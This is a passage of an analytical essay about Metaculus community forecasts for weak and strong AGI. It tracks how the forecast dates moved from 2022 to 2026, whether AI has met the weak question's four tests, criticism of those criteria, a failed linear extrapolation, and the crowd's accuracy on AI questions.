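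*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tests for slow updating directly, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If forecasters were slow, a rise one day would tend to be followed by another the next. In most cases, a forecast that had risen tended to fall back instead, probably because a few noisy individual forecasts had moved it. The questions with the most forecasts had slight momentum from one day to the next, with a correlation of roughly 0.1, but none over two days. The test can rule out a large lag of a few days on typical questions, but it doesn't show whether forecasters were six years late on AI.

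Metaculus' earlier record on AI gave no clear reason to expect dates to fall. A month before the fall, in *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), Alexander cited an analysis of resolved AI questions that found weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. He contrasted this with a question about when programs would write programs. In late 2020 the community predicted January 2027, but OpenAI met the criteria about six months later with Codex, a model that writes computer code. Alexander's own forecast had been about as late as the community's. He remarked that forecasters tend to underestimate how easily a good prototype can satisfy a question's wording without being the breakthrough they have in mind. Johnston learned a similar lesson from Gato.

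### A forecast of the forecast

Metaculus users had been doing what Yudkowsky suggested since 2020. On question 4815, they predicted the date that top forecasters would give for AGI on 1 July 2022. The crowd expected May 2035, but the answer was June 2030.

Question 4815 is almost certainly the weak question. The strong one didn't open until 23 August 2020, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). June 2030 is also close to the weak question's date in early July 2022, but six years before the date artifex gave for the strong question that month.

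The answer came before the crowd's interquartile range, which alone doesn't show poor forecasting, since a quarter of answers should do so even when forecasters are well calibrated. Metaculus gave the crowd a positive baseline score, meaning it did better than a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the allowed dates. Still, the weak question stood at 2032 in August 2020, so a forecaster who predicted no change would have come closer than the crowd.

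Question 4815 stayed open until 26 April 2022, after the fall that Alexander reported, and by 21 April the forecast on the weak question had already fallen to January 2032. Some gap between the two was reasonable, because top forecasters might give a later date than the whole community, as they later did by about a year. But a gap of more than three years suggests that most of the 81 forecasters hadn't come back to update. By the square-root rule, about nine of them could have changed the prediction substantially.

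## How have the forecasts and the criticisms held up since 2022?

Neither question had resolved by October 2026. At that time, the Metaculus forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weak question and 8 November 2030 for the strong one. Four years earlier, the dates had been 2028 and 2040. Over that period of very fast progress in AI, the strong date moved more than nine years closer, while the weak date hardly changed.

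### The dates since 2022

The forecast readings for March 2023 and early 2025 are less exact than the others. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* gives only rough dates for the first, and *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives only a year for the second.

| Date of reading | Weak question | Strong question | Source |
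|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | October 2027 | | Metaculus |
| March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | | Anthony |
| Early 2025 | | 2030 | *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | Anthony |
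| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 | Metaculus; Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| By October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

Both forecast dates moved earlier in the winter of 2022–23, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 magazine essay on AI forecasts, Alexander wrote that neither release affected the weak question very much. But its date moved two years earlier, which halved the forecast wait from nearly five years to a little over two, though the change looks small on a plot that starts at 2055.

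The forecast date for weak AGI then moved later for three years. It was a little over two years away in March 2023, and two years away in December 2024, October 2025 and June 2026. Alexander's essay mentions Platt's Law, the observation that people always expect transformative AI in about 30 years, and the weak AGI forecast looked like a two-year version of it.

Forecasting the same wait year after year can be reasonable. If the chance of success is the same every month and the median wait is two years, then 39 months, the time from March 2023 to June 2026, will pass without success about one time in three. But AI was improving so quickly that the monthly chance should have been rising and the wait shrinking. The steady wait makes more sense if forecasters were waiting for something other than better AI.

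The forecast date for strong AGI moved from about 2033 to 2030, back to 2033, and then to late 2030. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cited the slip from 2030 to 2033 as an example of forecasters postponing a prediction that hadn't come true. The complaint was reasonable in 2025, but the slip had reversed by October 2026. The forecast had also become less uncertain, with its interquartile range shrinking from almost 17 years in October 2025 to eight and a half years in October 2026.

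### The four tests in 2026

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, posted that AI had met three of the weak question's four requirements. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only *Montezuma's Revenge*. But the question requires a single system to meet all four requirements, and he named three different models.

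AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes the same distinction about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI had just reported that a more capable internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open problem about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra then formalized and checked the proof. The solution is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

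No AI has been shown to meet the Turing test requirement. Mollick counted GPT-4.5's result as equivalent to the Loebner standard, but the contest has ended, so no developer can settle the matter by entering it. AGI Society's only evidence for Astra came from earlier GPT models. One Manifold trader said that a very capable system might still be unconvincing when it pretends to be a person.

The Winograd test is probably the easiest to settle. GPT-3 scored about 78 percent on Winogrande in OpenAI's own 2020 results, and the requirement is 90, so it was a poor choice to credit with passing. Models have improved greatly since then, and a developer could test a current one quickly and cheaply.

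The score of 600 required on the SAT is plainly within Astra's ability, since OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The difficulty is the rule that the training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train on huge collections of text from the internet, and another Manifold trader doubted that anybody would remove SAT questions "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". If the people judging the question apply that rule strictly, even a much better model could fail because of its training data.

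*Montezuma's Revenge* is the only test that models may still be unable to pass. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) describes how GPT-4o worked out that it should fetch the key but couldn't control the character well enough to do it. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 other Atari games. They paused each game while the model was thinking, so slowness wasn't the problem. The models often misjudged which way objects were moving, and some kept repeating a sequence of moves whatever was on the screen. For 16 of the games, the researchers found a program trained specifically for that game, and it came first in 14 of them.

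That is indirect evidence, because Fu and colleagues left out games with sparse feedback, and sparse feedback is what makes *Montezuma's Revenge* hard. Their models are also older than Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on a test in which a system has to work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels. This suggests that Astra could work out what to do in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but not that it could time a jump over a rolling skull, which Fu and colleagues' results give more reason to doubt.

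Even if one system can pass all four tests, someone still has to demonstrate it. A developer gains little from having the system play a 1980s video game for up to 100 hours, arranging a Turing test in the style of a defunct contest, and checking its training data for SAT papers. But the resolution rules also accept a credible and confident statement from the developer. A company might make one for the publicity, and the question could then resolve quickly.

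### Are these the right tests?

Critics have called the weak question both too easy and too hard. Ryan Carey warned in April 2022 that AI had almost solved the four tasks and that solving them wouldn't amount to automating human work. David Mathers made a similar point in March 2023 in the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. He thought the tests were unimportant in themselves and said people were assuming a connection between them and the changes they cared about.

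Carey was right about the gap between tests and work. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) found that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, even though models could by then do things far harder than an SAT paper. But the "almost" in the title is an important qualification, because the Atari test was still open four and a half years after the 2022 fall in forecasts.

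Metaculus forecasters seem to have accepted part of this criticism. Their forecast for the time between weak AGI and superintelligence rose from about six months in April 2022 to 28 months by October 2026, with an interquartile range from 8 months to almost ten years. They therefore considered passing the weak tests much less informative about what would come next.

The opposite complaint is that one game requirement is keeping the weak question open even though AI has effectively met it. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says the question has seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020. The blogger built a simplified platform game and gave it to Operator, an OpenAI program that uses a computer by looking at the screen. Operator identified what most of the objects did but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't detect that it was climbing. It finished after the blogger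 told it to keep pressing "up". whybyfire concluded that AI now met the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement as its author originally intended.

That is too generous, because the requirement is for a system that learns from the picture on the screen, and Operator needed a person to tell it what was happening there. The post also mistakenly lists a two-hour Turing test among the weak question's requirements, when that test belongs to the strong question.

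But whybyfire concedes that forecasting questions need precise criteria to resolve fairly, and one Manifold market shows the problems that arise without them. Victor Li's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* started from the Metaculus forecast but let industry experts decide the outcome. One trader objected that asking people in the industry was like asking a car salesman how good the car is. Another asked what would happen if experts agreed that a system was weak AGI but it definitely couldn't solve *Montezuma's Revenge*. Li expected AI to reach that level but bet against it because he doubted that the experts would admit it, so the market's price was partly a forecast of what experts would be willing to say.

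In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Both men's companies would benefit if people believed them. A forecasting question that could resolve on such statements would be of little use. That is a good reason to accept an awkward list of tests, but not to call the result "AGI". Erich Grunewald made this distinction in 2023, when a reader asked why anybody was still forecasting weak AGI after GPT-4. He answered that people were forecasting the specific resolution criteria, not weak AGI.

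### The line that reached the calendar

In 2023, a LessWrong commenter plotted every past forecast on the strong question and drew a straight line through them. On that line, the predicted date of AGI moved 5.5 years earlier each year. The commenter extended the line to the day when forecasters would be predicting AGI that same day, which was 9 October 2025.

The arithmetic is simple. If the forecast date D falls by r years each year, the calendar also moves one year towards it, so the gap closes by r + 1 years per year:

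time until they meet = (D − today) / (r + 1)

In late March 2023, the fitted line was at about 2039.6, which was 16.4 years ahead of the current date. Dividing that gap by 6.5 gives two and a half years until the two meet. But the actual forecast was then about 2033, and the same slope starting from there would have met the current date in autumn 2024. An earlier download of the data had given a slope of 6.5 years per year and a meeting point in June 2025. When the commenter used only forecasts from 2022 onwards, the slope became 16 years per year and the projected date for AGI became October 31, 2023.

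In October 2025, the forecast date for strong AGI was June 2033, close to where it had been in March 2023. The linear extrapolation had assumed that one steep fall would continue at the same rate. Another commenter had warned that the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance, and the 2021 forecasts would have been a good test of this. They were moving later, so a line through them would have sloped upwards, and if it rose by more than a year per year, the forecast date would always have stayed ahead of the current date.

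The extrapolation also added no information about AI to what the forecasters already had. Anybody who believed it in March 2023 should have entered a date of 2025 then, and if enough people had done so, the line would have been wrong immediately. Its failure doesn't show that AGI is far off. The strong date fell by more than two years between June and October 2026. Extrapolating from those two readings would put AGI less than a year away, but there is no more reason to believe this extrapolation than the earlier one.

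### Is the crowd any good at this?

Guy Raveh, another commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, thought the AGI dates gave no more information than flipping a coin to choose between two periods. Vasco Grilo replied with Brier scores for yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25 on his scale.

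| Time before resolution | Community prediction, all questions | Community prediction, AI questions | Metaculus prediction, AI questions | Number of AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 46 |
| 1 month | 0.112 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 13 |
| 3 years | 0.133 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 1 |

Community predictions on AI questions made a year ahead were slightly less accurate than always saying 50 percent, which supports Raveh's criticism. The "Metaculus prediction", a combined forecast that gave more weight to people with good records, did much better, but the AGI dates that people quote are community predictions.

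Alexander used a different comparison by Grilo, which tested Metaculus against Laplace's rule of succession on 1,373 questions, 56 of them about AI. The rule estimates a probability only from how often something has happened before. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance of another at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Metaculus beat the rule by 0.88 points on AI questions and by 1.25 on all questions. Alexander described the advantage on AI as about half as big, but by these figures it was 70 percent as big. He concluded that the AI forecasts were better than nothing but worse than the others, and noted that Metaculus might choose harder questions about AI.

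These results cover yes-or-no questions, mostly with answers a few months away. Only one of the AI questions in Grilo's table had a forecast made three years ahead, and one question isn't enough to tell whether a crowd can predict the date of something a decade away. The results do remove one argument for trusting the AGI dates, that Metaculus has a good record in general, because its displayed forecasts on AI did not have a good record in 2023.

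Alexander also looked at whether the AGI forecasts were stable, which can be checked before AGI arrives. He found that the predicted date had moved 20 years closer after GPT-3, 15 years further away "for approximately no reason", and then closer again in 2022. In comments on the site, some forecasters explained why they had changed their forecasts that spring. One said PaLM showed that Google could improve its models by spending more money, without new theory. Another said the recent papers confirmed a trend that had only been plausible before. Kokotajlo hadn't forecast on the question for about two years, but returned to it in April and May and thought it through again. So at least a few people changed their forecasts because of evidence or reflection, though Alexander still thought the result unimpressive.

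Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months, and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's guess, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one such problem.

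Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work on other subjects have produced forecasts that were too slow every year. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, such as Navier–Stokes, before the year ended. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, had described how forecasts could come to be too slow. If a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always says 0 will usually have a better record than one who says 2 percent, until it happens. Forecasters who earned their reputations while technology was changing slowly may have learned to expect too little change.

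Todd's examples are weak evidence that the Metaculus dates are also too late. They aren't independent, since one unexpectedly fast trend improved the mathematics scores, the coding scores and the length of task that AI could complete. They also cover only eighteen months, and most of the forecasts came from groups other than the Metaculus crowd. Over much of the same period, the forecast for the weak question was too early. In March 2023, forecasters gave it an even chance of resolving by about mid-2025, and it didn't. A well-calibrated crowd will miss that way half the time, so this single miss isn't evidence of bias. But somebody could have underestimated nearly every benchmark in Todd's review and still have given too early a date for the weak question, because a higher FrontierMath score doesn't show that an AI can get through the 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the question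 also requires.
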